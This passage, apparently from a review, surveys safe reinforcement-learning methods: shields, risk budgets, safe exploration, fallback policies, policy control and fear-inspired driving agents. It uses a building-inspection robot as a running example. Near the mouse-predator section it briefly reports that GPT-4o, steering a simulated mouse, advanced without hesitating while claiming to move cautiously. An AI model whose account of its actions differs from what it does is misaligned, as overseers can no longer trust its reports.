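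The δ-shield tolerates some risk. It blocks an action only if the chance of disaster afterwards is too many times the lowest chance available from the same state. But if a robot can stay in the corridor at no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, because any nonzero chance exceeds every multiple of zero. An additive version uses the difference instead of the ratio. It can let the robot through doorways, but like any trigger it doesn't limit the total risk.

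Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and avoid interfering with any policy that meets it. Suppose the limit for a mission is 5%, and a lift takes the robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. Each floor has one doorway, and entering it carries a 10% chance of a fall. A policy that enters on only one of the floors has a total risk of 5%, while a policy that enters on whichever floor it reaches has a risk of 10%. If the shield allows entry on both floors, it lets through the policy that breaks the limit. If it blocks entry on either floor, it interferes with the policy that enters only on that floor, which meets the limit.

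Their own shields don't allow every safe policy. Each begins as a classical shield and gains permissions one at a time, keeping a new one only if the riskiest policy it would then allow is still within the limit. It can gain permissions between missions, from a log of what the policy tried to do, but not during one. If it could, the check would approve entry on whichever of the two floors the lift reached, because the shield doesn't yet allow entry on the other. Each approval is safe alone, but the policy would end up entering on either floor, with a 10% chance of a fall.

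In the simulated drone-delivery task shown in the table, an agent that ignored safety had a 24% chance of crashing without a shield.

| Shield | 5% limit: crashes, actions allowed | 20% limit: crashes, actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0%, 21% | 0%, 21% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.1%, 21% | 24%, 100% |
| Built up between runs | 4.9%, 25% | 16%, 54% |
| Built beforehand from a log | 5.0%, 26% | 20%, 66% |

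The δ-shield blocked nearly as much as the classical shield at the lower risk limit. At the higher limit, it blocked nothing, and the risk exceeded the limit. The other shields used most of the risk they were allowed, but they needed large logs and an exact model of the task.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava with a shield whose risk threshold is set to 1% or 0.1%. The threshold determines how close the shield lets the agent get to the lava.

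### An unseen drop

The robot's engineer doesn't know the true chance of a fall at each doorway. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an interval for each probability from data and build the shield for the worst values in those intervals. The shield also keeps a violation budget, which is the chance of disaster that the agent may still run. If the budget is *y* and the worst-case chance of a fall at the next doorway is *q*, the budget after a safe pass is at most

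$$y'=\frac{y-q}{1-q}$$

Suppose the robot starts a mission with a budget of 5%, and *q* is 1% at every doorway. After one safe pass it has about 4.0% left, and after five it has 0.1%, so the shield blocks the sixth doorway. The total risk of the five passes is 4.9%. A simple 2% trigger would have let the robot continue.

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield allows meets the limit, both during learning and afterwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on simulated media streaming and two grid games, using intervals that should all be correct with 95% confidence. When data were scarce, agents with shields built from single best estimates often exceeded the limit. Agents with the interval-based shields stayed within it but earned less reward, and in one game these shields could not be built from the smallest samples. Each safety test used only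 15 episodes for each of three training runs, so the proof is better evidence than the tests that the rate of rare disasters stays within the limit.

The data came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Data from a real robot may not include the most important outcome. A shield that uses best estimates assigns zero probability to any outcome missing from its data. Using intervals avoids this if the engineer lists a fall as a possible outcome of crossing any sill. After 370 safe passes over one type of sill, the upper end of a 95% interval for the chance of a fall is still about 1%, so the shield continues to count that risk at each crossing.

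If the engineer doesn't know which outcomes are possible, no amount of data can prove that a particular outcome never happens. The usual solution is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, about 370 passes with the same safe result rule out any other result with 95% confidence. But if a rotten floor gives way once in 1,000 passes, the robot has a 69% chance of completing 370 passes without a fall, and the shield would then treat the floor as safe. Over the next 200 passes, the chance of a fall would be about 18%.

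Some shields keep learning after the robot starts work. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such shield and notes that collecting useful data can mean exploring beyond what the current shield allows. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned critic instead of a model. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and its theory covers only environments without randomness.

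### Safe regions that grow

An engineer who has no model of the whole building may still know one safe setting and be able to work outwards from it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at untested settings and becomes less certain farther from the data. Suppose the engineer wants to find the best speed for crossing a sill without tilting the robot by more than 10°. If *u*(*x*) is the upper bound on the tilt at a tested speed *x*, and the tilt can't change by more than *L* degrees for each metre per second, another speed *x′* is safe when

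$$u(x)+L\,|x'-x|\le 10$$

If *L* is 40 and the upper bound at 0.1 metres per second is 3°, the robot may test speeds up to 0.275 metres per second. If testing that speed gives an upper bound of 5°, the safe region extends to 0.4 metres per second. SafeOpt chooses each test from within the safe region, favouring uncertain settings that might be the best or might enlarge the region.

Early versions could tune only a few parameters and usually ignored how one action affects the next state. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to sequences of actions, but Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the guarantees of that method relied on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step. Some later methods require the agent to be able to return to a safe state from anywhere it goes. Without this requirement, a robot might safely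 roll down a ramp that is too steep to climb and get stuck at the bottom.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) combines a growing safe region with a shield. The method uses some of the new data to propose a larger region and the rest to certify it. Splitting the data is sensible because data that happen to make a region look safe are a poor check on whether it is.

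SafeOpt works less well for positions near a drop than for speeds. A robot can sit level two centimetres from an edge and fall once it crosses the edge. If the tilt can go from 0° to 90° within two centimetres, *L* must be at least 45° per centimetre. With an upper bound of 1° at the current position, each test would then extend the safe region by only two millimetres. With a much smaller *L*, the region would grow faster but could extend over the edge. SafeOpt also needs the engineer to have a safe setting from which to expand.

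### A behaviour to fall back on

An animal's fallback is to run for a refuge. This works only if it can get there in time, so a good escape route matters as much as the refuge. But neither guarantees survival. In Bach and colleagues' token-collecting game, the predator caught healthy players in 72% of chases even though they had a safe square to run to. In nature, many animals die before they reach shelter, and the species survives if enough of the others breed, but the owner of a single robot can't accept such losses because there are no others to make up for them.

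Robots can also make sure they have a way back to safety before they need it. Koller and colleagues (2018) planned movements so that a backup policy could always take over. Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) trained a recovery policy alongside the task policy, and switched to the recovery policy when a safety critic's risk score exceeded a threshold.

Wendl and colleagues start from a conservative policy, which an engineer can train in a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the robot take an exploratory action only if

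$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Here *c*_{<t} is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and *d* is the budget. *Q* is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the conservative policy. It includes a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble, which raises the estimate for unfamiliar actions. If the total reaches the budget, the conservative policy takes over.

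Suppose the damage budget is 10, the robot has already caused 4 units of damage, and discounting is negligible. Entering a doorway and then retreating should cause 3 more, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 9, so the robot may enter. At a less familiar doorway with the same expected damage but a penalty of 4, the total would be 11, and the robot would retreat instead.

SOOPER plans its exploration in a learned simulation, with a bonus for uncertain actions. Each simulated run ends when the rule would trigger the fallback, and the agent receives as its reward a low estimate of what the conservative policy would earn from there. This encourages it to find ways to earn more than the conservative policy without triggering the fallback. In two tasks, a version without these early endings kept incurring high costs.

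The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost depended on the car's speed when it hit a tyre and on whether it left the arena, both mistakes that a small car can withstand. The conservative policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the conservative policy. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a conservative policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without breaking the limit.

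In a simulated navigation task, a hand-written fallback that just braked also kept costs within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly than with the conservative policy. Agents that had to learn the task from scratch failed within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used. A fallback that can already do part of the task can therefore help the agent learn faster as well as keep it safe.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Their assumptions include smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model and a conservative policy that is safe under every plausible model. The rule still seems insufficient when harm is rare and sudden, because it counts the harm that has happened but not the risk already taken. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.05, and the robot can retreat safely after each doorway. At a doorway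 with a 1% chance of a fall, the cost so far is 0 and the predicted cost is 0.01, so the robot may enter. If it hasn't fallen, the same is true at each of the next 39 doorways. Over all 40, its chance of a fall is 33% and its expected cost is 0.33, more than six times the budget. A violation budget of 5% would have stopped it after five doorways. SOOPER's rule is better suited to harms such as scrapes, which add up before they become serious.

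The fallback can also fail when the robot needs it. Braking won't help once the front wheels are over an edge, nor will reversing at the bottom of a slippery ramp. If every floor in the simulator is solid, the conservative policy and the predicted costs may both be wrong in the same way, so the rule won't trigger a switch. SOOPER also learns in episodes, with a reset after each one. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an unsolved problem, and a robot exploring a building alone may have nobody to carry it back to its starting point.

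### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

An owner may also need to decide whether to install a new policy at all. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy π₀, an optimised but untested policy π₁ and a tolerance α for expected loss. They limit how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the safe one does:

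$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\propto\min\left(\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\right)$$

Here *x* is the situation and β is the likelihood-ratio bound. The ∝ means that the method rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the new policy.

To choose β, the method uses records of what happened under the safe policy. It gives more weight to actions that the limited policy would take more often. It also adds one imaginary record with the largest possible loss, in case the next outcome is worse than any so far. Then it raises β step by step and stops before the weighted average loss first exceeds α. It starts from the safe end because the loss may not rise steadily with β, so a larger value might pass by luck after a smaller one has failed.

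Suppose that at one type of doorway, the safe policy stays back 90% of the time, inspects 9% of the time and enters 1% of the time. The new policy stays back 10% of the time, inspects 20% of the time and enters 70% of the time. In 1,000 recorded decisions under the safe policy, the agent entered ten times, and one of those entries caused damage, which counts as a loss of 1.

| Bound β | Stay back | Inspect | Enter | Loss used in the check |
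|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 4.9% |
| 70 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 13.1% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the method would choose the value 10 from these four. The robot would then enter 25 times as often as before, based on data from ten entries. About half of the 4.9% comes from the imaginary record, which shows how little data there is.

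The safe policy must sometimes take the risky action. Always staying in the corridor is safe, but it is useless as a starting policy here because its probability of entering is zero. Multiplying that by β still gives zero, so the robot stays out whatever the bound. The method also can't start unless the owner already has a policy whose risk is below α.

The guarantee is also slightly looser than the tolerance, α. It allows an expected loss of up to α + max(α, *B* − α)ε, where *B* is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen bound depends on any one record. With α at 5%, *B* at 1 and ε at 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The proof uses exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

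The guarantee covers the average risk across situations and sets of records. A robot could meet a 1% tolerance even if it always fell at one doorway in 100. Prinster and colleagues say this kind of average is suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy but is less informative about a particular action.

None of the experiments used a robot. The first tested a related method that sets a cut-off on a language model's confidence instead of limiting a policy. The method removed doubtful claims from answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

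The second experiment did test policy control, using it to choose which records to learn from in three data tables. One table described the movements of a robot arm, but the experiment used no physical arm. Policy control kept violations of an artificial constraint to the 20% target while prediction errors fell, and it sometimes gave smaller errors than uncontrolled selection.

In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic test that imitates molecule design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer tests. A wasted test in a computer does little harm, so a tolerance that works well there is no guide to how often a robot can be allowed to fall.

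An agent can break safety limits during training even if its final policy meets them. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every policy that runs during training to meet the constraints, including slightly altered versions used only to find out which changes help. Their method pushes the policy away from a limit more strongly as the policy gets closer, and takes steps small enough not to cross it. The method needs a starting policy that meets every constraint with some margin. In tests on a synthetic problem and a language model, it stayed within the limits throughout, while a method with adjustable penalties came closer to the best reward but repeatedly crossed the limits.

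### When to do nothing

Sometimes an agent's best choice is not to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that sees one input at a time and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or follows an existing policy. Acting can earn at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually as inputs become less familiar.

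They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with making the best choice every time. Their first result is that an agent that always acts on its first input can have infinite expected regret if inputs are sometimes so unfamiliar that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they take this risk. The second result is that caution can't help if every input is very unfamiliar. The agent can't find out whether acting is safe without risking a catastrophe, and it may lose a great deal by always abstaining.

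Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar situation. It divides that region into small boxes and acts in each one until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero, but very slowly when inputs have many dimensions. If we ignore logarithms and inputs outside the region, halving the average regret takes about 8 times as many decisions with one dimension and about 4,000 times as many with ten, which is far fewer dimensions than a camera image has.

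The trusted region also grows with the number of decisions the agent expects to make, because a longer run gives it more chances to make up for a mistake. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of that number, or about 5.3 for 200 doorways and 13.8 for a million. Expanding the region for longer runs makes no sense for a robot whose first fall ends the run. Inside the region, the algorithm would keep sending the robot through one type of doorway until it had fallen often enough to show that the type was dangerous. The assumption of gradual change is supposed to keep those losses tolerable, but it does not hold at a sill.

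Unlike this agent, which learns nothing when it abstains, the inspection robot can stop at the doorway and look, or ask a person. But stopping isn't always safe, for example in the path of a closing fire door.

### A changed building

Every method so far depends on information that can go out of date. If builders remove a floor, the shield's model, the safe region and the records behind β no longer match the building. Prinster and colleagues note that their method may need recalibrating when situations change, but the robot also needs a rule for what to do until the recalibration is done.

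Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes tightening the threshold when the environment is about to change faster than the agent can adapt. One network summarises recent events as a point in an abstract space, and another predicts where that point will soon be. The distance between the two points is the forecast change *A*. The agent's capacity *C* comes from earlier changes after which its rate of violations returned to an acceptable level in time. If ρ is *A* divided by *C*, the threshold on an action's predicted danger is

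$$\tau=\tau_0-\lambda\max(0,\ \rho-1)$$

Here λ determines how quickly the threshold tightens, and is not a Lagrange multiplier. With a normal threshold of 2% and λ at 1%, a forecast change of 1.5 times the agent's capacity lowers the threshold to 1.5%, and a change of three times its capacity lowers it to zero. A shield replaces any action whose danger exceeds the threshold with the least dangerous action below it, or with a fallback if no action is below it. The full method also subtracts a penalty for danger from the reward during these periods.

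Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept changing. In the 1,000 steps after a change, an agent with no safeguard was in an unsafe state 6.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the full method. But the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each period contained about 500 more changes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the car recovered from any one of them.

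Some of the published figures also contradict each other. With the shield alone, the average rate over the 1,000 steps after a change was 5.1%, but the highest rate over any 1,000 steps was 3.4%. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the two figures must come from different data or calculations. The experiment didn't include a shield with a fixed threshold for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from tightening the threshold. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the evaluation doesn't fully measure how well the car did its task, so the car may have gained some of the extra safety by making less progress.

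The method guarantees only that, if the danger estimates rank actions correctly, replacing an action above the threshold doesn't increase the predicted risk of the next step. It also needs a trend to forecast, such as traffic getting heavier around the car over several minutes, so it can't anticipate builders removing a floor overnight. The capacity *C* comes from occasions when the agent made mistakes and recovered, but a robot can't recover from falling down a lift shaft. For planned building work, the operator would do better to withdraw the robot's permission to enter the affected floors until someone has inspected them.

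## Agents built with fear-like mechanisms

Some engineers try to build animal caution into a learning agent. They give it a signal they call fear, a memory that exaggerates threatening events, or a separate system for emergencies. They report that the agent then collides less or behaves more like a mouse. The inspection robot's engineer needs to know whether these mechanisms add anything to a cost budget, a safety critic or a shield.

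### Mice and an agent facing the same predator

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) repeatedly put eight thirsty mice in a hexagonal arena with obstacles and a robot predator. A mouse had to cross the arena to get water, and the robot blasted it with air when they were within 27.5 cm of each other. When the robot lost sight of the mouse, it searched a randomly chosen hidden spot.

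The researchers then trained an agent in a simulated copy of the arena, using TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without being caught and −1 for an air blast. It could see the predator only when nothing blocked its view. The researchers later modified the agent to make it more cautious.

| | Mice | Original agent | Modified agent |
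|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal uncaught | 86% | about 80% | not given |
| Runs with waiting near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

A run counts as waiting if the mouse or agent moved less than a tenth of the arena's width in its first six steps (1.5 seconds). The mice also followed the walls in about 70% of their runs, while the original agent never did.

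Han and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 1 for water and a penalty of 1 for the puff of air that follows capture. They chose equal numbers because both outcomes are mild, which is reasonable. With these rewards, any crossing with less than a 50% chance of capture is better than staying put, so an agent that accepts a 20% chance of a puff isn't reckless. Han and colleagues conclude that such agents lack an instinct for self-preservation and will risk "death" to save a little time, but nothing in the agent's rewards represents death.

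The rewards don't fully explain the agent's hurry, though. The discount was 0.995 per step, so seven extra steps reduce the value of reaching the goal by only about 3%. If waiting lowered the chance of capture from 20% to below about 19%, waiting would have been worthwhile even with equal rewards. The predator caught the mice in 14% of runs. Either the agent had failed to find a better strategy, or waiting works less well in the simulation than in the real arena. The modified agent's capture rate would help show which.

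### A larger penalty and a penalty for variance

Many learning algorithms store past experiences and train on them repeatedly. The first modification, which Han and colleagues call a Trauma-Inspired Safety Buffer, multiplies the penalty in every threatening experience by 200 when the agent trains on it. With this change, the agent took more varied routes and followed walls more, but it still did not wait. Smaller factors changed its behaviour little, and larger ones slowed its training. In short tests, the agent also learned best when threatening experiences made up half of each batch, but the longer experiments relied mainly on multiplying the penalties.

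Multiplying every stored penalty by 200 has much the same effect as setting the penalty at 200 from the start. The highest acceptable chance of capture then falls from 50% to 1/201, or about 0.5%. Han and colleagues took the idea of giving bad experiences more weight from research on trauma, but they arrived at the number 200 by trial and error. They also tried an existing method that replays informative experiences more often without enlarging the penalty. It sped up learning but hardly changed what the agent did, which suggests that the size of the penalty matters more than the replay.

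The second modification produced the waiting. When the agent updates its estimate of an action's value, it aims for

$$y=r+\gamma\left[Q(s',\pi(s'))-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_{a}\,Q(s',a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state, and *Q* is the estimated value of an action there. The last term lowers the value of states where the estimates vary widely. Five networks each score 400 possible actions, and the variance is calculated across all 2,000 scores.

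Han and colleagues describe this variance as uncertainty, but much of it may reflect how much the choice of action matters. At the edge of a lift shaft that the inspection robot has already mapped, driving forward is disastrous and reversing is harmless, so the variance is large even though neither outcome is uncertain. If the robot is already sliding towards the shaft and no action can save it, the variance is zero. Disagreement between the five networks also adds to the total, but the agent cannot separate its contribution from the rest. Engineers can measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing the networks' scores for the same action.

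The two modifications also strengthen each other. Suppose one action in 100 leads to certain capture and the rest are worth 1. If capture is worth −1 and α is 0.1, the variance penalty is about 0.004. If capture is worth −200, the penalty is about 40, or 40 times the reward for reaching the goal. An engineer who changes the capture penalty therefore has to choose α again.

Han and colleagues first tried penalising every surprising state. This did not make the agent wait, and it seemed to cancel some of the effect of the larger capture penalty. They suggest that the surprise penalty also discouraged surprising moves from danger to safety.

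### Resembling a mouse

The modified agent waits about as often as a mouse, but Han and colleagues don't report its capture rate, so we can't tell from their results whether it is safer. Waiting may let it see where the predator is, or it may just give the predator twice as long to find it.

The overlap figure is weak evidence even of resemblance. It measures only whether the mice and the agent visited the same places, not how often or in what order. The mice covered 77% of the arena and the original agent 21.3%, so their overlap could hardly have exceeded 28% on any route. By the usual measures of overlap, an agent that wandered over the entire arena would score at least 77%.

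Han and colleagues also took the modified agent's runs from two agents with different values of α. They warn elsewhere in the paper that combining runs can make exploration look broader than it was in any single run. Training was also unstable, and the cautious behaviour appeared only with particular settings. They call the method a proof of concept.

Training an agent on records of real mice is a more direct way to make it behave like a mouse. Han and colleagues tried several such methods. Two reproduced the mice's routes but not their waiting, and a third, implicit Q-learning, reproduced both. However, there was too little data to learn a fully accurate policy.

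The behaviour taken from the mice was worth trying, but whether it suits the inspection robot depends on the hazard. If the robot waits at a doorway, a person pushing a trolley may come into view, but a lift shaft will look the same a minute later.

The paper also reports a small test in which GPT-4 (GPT-4o, according to an appendix) steered the simulated mouse. The model moved the mouse into the arena without hesitating, while writing that it was moving cautiously. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The prompt also contained an instruction to take one small step each turn and an example answer that moved towards the goal, but nothing about waiting.

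### Fear in self-driving cars

The best-known fear-based driving method is fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning (FNI-RL), which researchers at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore and their colleagues modelled on the amygdala and published in 2024. According to NTU's *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (2024), the method's fear signal combines anticipated harm with uncertainty. NTU reports that FNI-RL had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs and performed better than human drivers when another vehicle suddenly cut in.

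Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, describe FNI-RL as a contest between two agents. The driver maximises reward while keeping its total fear within a limit, and the other agent tries to increase that fear, so the driver trains against unusually hostile traffic.

Much of the machinery predates the comparison with the amygdala. *FNI-RL*, whose developers posted its code as TMIS-Turbo, acknowledges the code of two earlier methods. The first, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), trains an ensemble of models and uses them to simulate a few steps ahead from situations the agent has already met. The second, from *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), derives a cautious penalty from a linear program and adjusts it using feedback from the environment.

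Other researchers have added curiosity or memory. Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, limit a vehicle's policy according to the hazards it predicts while encouraging exploration. They also choose which experiences to replay based on how threatening and unfamiliar they are. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also uses the amygdala as its model, and describes fear as an estimate that draws on remembered encounters.

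### A threshold that falls with novelty

Hu later helped to develop self-aware guided exploration (SAGE), which *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* introduced in August 2026. At each step, SAGE calculates

$$F=\beta\,\hat c+(1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma,\qquad \tau=\tau_{\max}-\rho\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

The fear *F* is a weighted average of ĉ, the predicted chance of a safety violation, and σ̂, the model's uncertainty. The threshold τ falls from its maximum to its minimum as ρ, a measure of novelty, rises from 0 to 1. When *F* exceeds τ, an expert takes control for a short time. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy.

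Unfamiliarity therefore both raises fear and lowers the threshold. Suppose β is 0.5 and τ ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. At a familiar doorway with an uncertainty of 0.1 and τ at 0.4, the inspection robot would call the expert only if the predicted chance of harm exceeded 70%. At an unfamiliar doorway with an uncertainty of 0.6, the higher fear alone would reduce that figure to 20%. If τ also fell to 0.2, the robot would call the expert even when it predicted no harm at all. This may be sensible when calling the expert takes little time or effort, but neither τ nor *F* directly measures how much risk the robot accepts.

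The uncertainty term is also flawed because it averages the random variation that each model in an ensemble predicts and ignores how far the models' predictions differ. If one model predicts that the robot will stop before a sill and another predicts that it will roll over the edge, σ̂ is still low as long as each model predicts little random variation. A noisy sensor can also make σ̂ high in a corridor that the robot has crossed many times.

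SAGE measures novelty as the difference between the state it predicted and the state it then observed, so it can detect novelty only after the agent has moved. This gives a useful warning to a car that has been mispredicting traffic for several seconds, but an agent at a sill may fall the first time its prediction is wrong.

SAGE uses fear during training as well. A Lagrange multiplier keeps average fear below a target, and a violation ends the run with a large penalty. The size of that penalty relies on an assumption from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, that once an agent is doomed, the violation happens within *H* steps. Leaving out the fear term, the penalty is

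$$c^{*}=\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}(1-\gamma)}-\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, γ at 0.99 and *H* at 10, the penalty threshold is about 10.6. Above this threshold, any plan that is certain to crash is worth less than any plan that stays safe, whatever reward the agent collects before crashing.

A penalty for crashing does not make the agent refuse a small risk. Suppose a safe plan earns 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 50, and a faster plan earns 1 per step but has a 1% chance of a crash. The faster plan is worth about 99 even after the penalty, so the agent should choose it. Ruling out that choice would require a limit on the probability of a crash.

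### What the expert contributes

The main test of SAGE used recordings of real traffic from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The researchers altered the other vehicles' behaviour to create adversarial scenes, such as a car cutting in suddenly. They trained on 400 scenes and tested on another 100.

| Agent | Collisions in ordinary test scenes | Collisions in adversarial test scenes |
|---|---|---|
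| Standard agent | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE drove only about 5% slower than the standard agent in the adversarial scenes, so its lower speed probably explains little of the difference.

But SAGE could call an expert during training, and the other two agents could not. The expert was a separate policy that the researchers had trained with standard reinforcement learning. If it was no better than the standard agent in the table, copying it alone could not have reduced collisions to 13.2%. However, the researchers do not give the expert's collision rate, and they did not test SAGE without an expert or FNI-RL with one.

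The reward may also have put the standard agent at a disadvantage. The agent earned reward equal to the distance it advanced, and lost 1 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road. If the distance was in metres, the collision penalty cancelled only one metre of progress, although a collision that ended the run would also prevent the agent from earning more reward. SAGE's much larger crash penalty could explain part of its advantage. The researchers could check this by giving the standard agent the same penalty.

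In another test, agents learned one long route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to a different one. SAGE's performance fell less than that of the standard agent or FNI-RL, and it recovered faster. But SAGE could learn from an expert policy already trained on the new route, while the other agents had to discover the route themselves.

The same problem occurred in a simulated test in which a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked truck. The standard agent kept hitting the pedestrian even after long training, while SAGE learned to respond. SAGE's expert had learned from human drivers' demonstrations and corrections.

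The tests on a real wheeled robot are a fairer comparison, because two of the other methods also learned from people. The robot had to pass fixed obstacles in two layouts and a moving vehicle in two others, with 20 trials per layout.

| Method | Successes with fixed obstacles | Successes with a moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 25 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Conventional route planner | 40 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
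| HG-DAgger, which imitates human corrections | 37 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Multi-Hug RL, which adds human guidance to reinforcement learning | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| SAGE | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Overall, the standard agent succeeded in 59% of trials, the two human-guided methods in 88% and 84%, and SAGE in all of them. Guidance therefore seems to account for well over half of SAGE's advantage over the standard agent. The remaining gap is probably not due to chance, but it could come from the fear signal, the falling threshold, the way SAGE learns from the expert, or differences in the guidance each method received.

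SAGE gives an expert's action more weight when it estimates that the action is better than its own. In one layout with a moving obstacle, the expert usually stopped abruptly. Over nine rounds of practice and fine-tuning, SAGE found a route behind the vehicle instead. This is good evidence that SAGE can improve on the expert, at least in a layout where it has practised.

After eighty successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3.7% (at 95% confidence), which is about 18 times the inspection robot's 0.2% threshold. The researchers do not present SAGE as a guarantee of safety, and they acknowledge that the fear signal may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a situation is highly unusual.

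### Separate policies for planning and emergencies

Rong and colleagues published a driving method called Brain-SAD in September 2026. It calculates fear from predicted collision risk and uncertainty, using the same weighted average as SAGE. But it uses fear to choose between two policies, one for ordinary traffic and one for emergencies.

The choice depends on a "nervousness" signal and a "calmness" signal, which Rong and colleagues model on the brain chemicals norepinephrine and serotonin. Nervousness *N* accumulates fear, and calmness *S* accumulates its absence:

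$$N_t=\eta_N N_{t-1}+g_N F_t,\qquad S_t=\eta_S S_{t-1}+g_S(1-F_t)$$

The η values determine how long each signal lasts, and the *g* values how strongly it responds. If the two signals share the same settings and have equal weight, subtracting one from the other gives

$$S_t-N_t=\eta\,(S_{t-1}-N_{t-1})+g\,(1-2F_t)$$

In this simple case, the emergency policy takes over when a running average of fear rises above 0.5. The chemicals add nothing to the calculation beyond that average. Brain-SAD learns separate settings for the two signals, so nervousness can build up or fade at a different rate from calmness.

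Averaging prevents the car from switching back and forth, but it also delays the emergency response. With η at 0.9, a sudden rise in fear from 0.1 to 0.9 would take seven steps to trigger a switch. Each step in the simulation lasts a tenth of a second, so a car travelling at 9 metres per second would cover about 6 metres before switching. The car may respond faster with the learned settings.

The policy for ordinary traffic maximises reward while keeping a "fear cost" within a limit, again with a Lagrange multiplier. That cost combines a standard long-term cost estimate with the fear assigned to each possible action. Rong and colleagues criticise FNI-RL because its fear depends only on the current situation, so every action the car could take next gets the same fear value. The criticism is fair if they describe FNI-RL correctly. But the safety critics that engineers already use, which are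 not modelled on the brain, also score actions separately, such as creeping over a sill and crossing it at full speed.

The emergency policy proposes an action, and a filter replaces it with the nearest one that brakes hard enough and keeps steering and acceleration within fixed limits. If another vehicle is at distance *D*, the gap is closing at speed *v*, and the car must keep a distance of at least *D*₀, the required deceleration is

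$$\frac{v^2}{2(D-D_0)}$$

When the gap is 12 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, the car must brake at 5 metres per second squared to keep a minimum distance of 2 metres. This calculation is ordinary mechanics, and the filter works like a shield.

Rong and colleagues removed parts of Brain-SAD to see what each contributed. They ran each version for 450 episodes at a simulated intersection of medium difficulty. Success means finishing without a collision.

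| Version | Success | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.6% | 22.3 s |
| Random choice between the two policies | 96.0% | 28.6 s |
| Ordinary policy alone | 97.3% | 29.8 s |
| Ordinary policy alone, without the fear cost | 93.6% | 29.8 s |
| Emergency policy alone | 93.3% | 23.3 s |
| Emergency policy alone, without the braking requirement | 92.0% | 24.2 s |
| Emergency policy alone, without any limits on its actions | 82.0% | 26.4 s |

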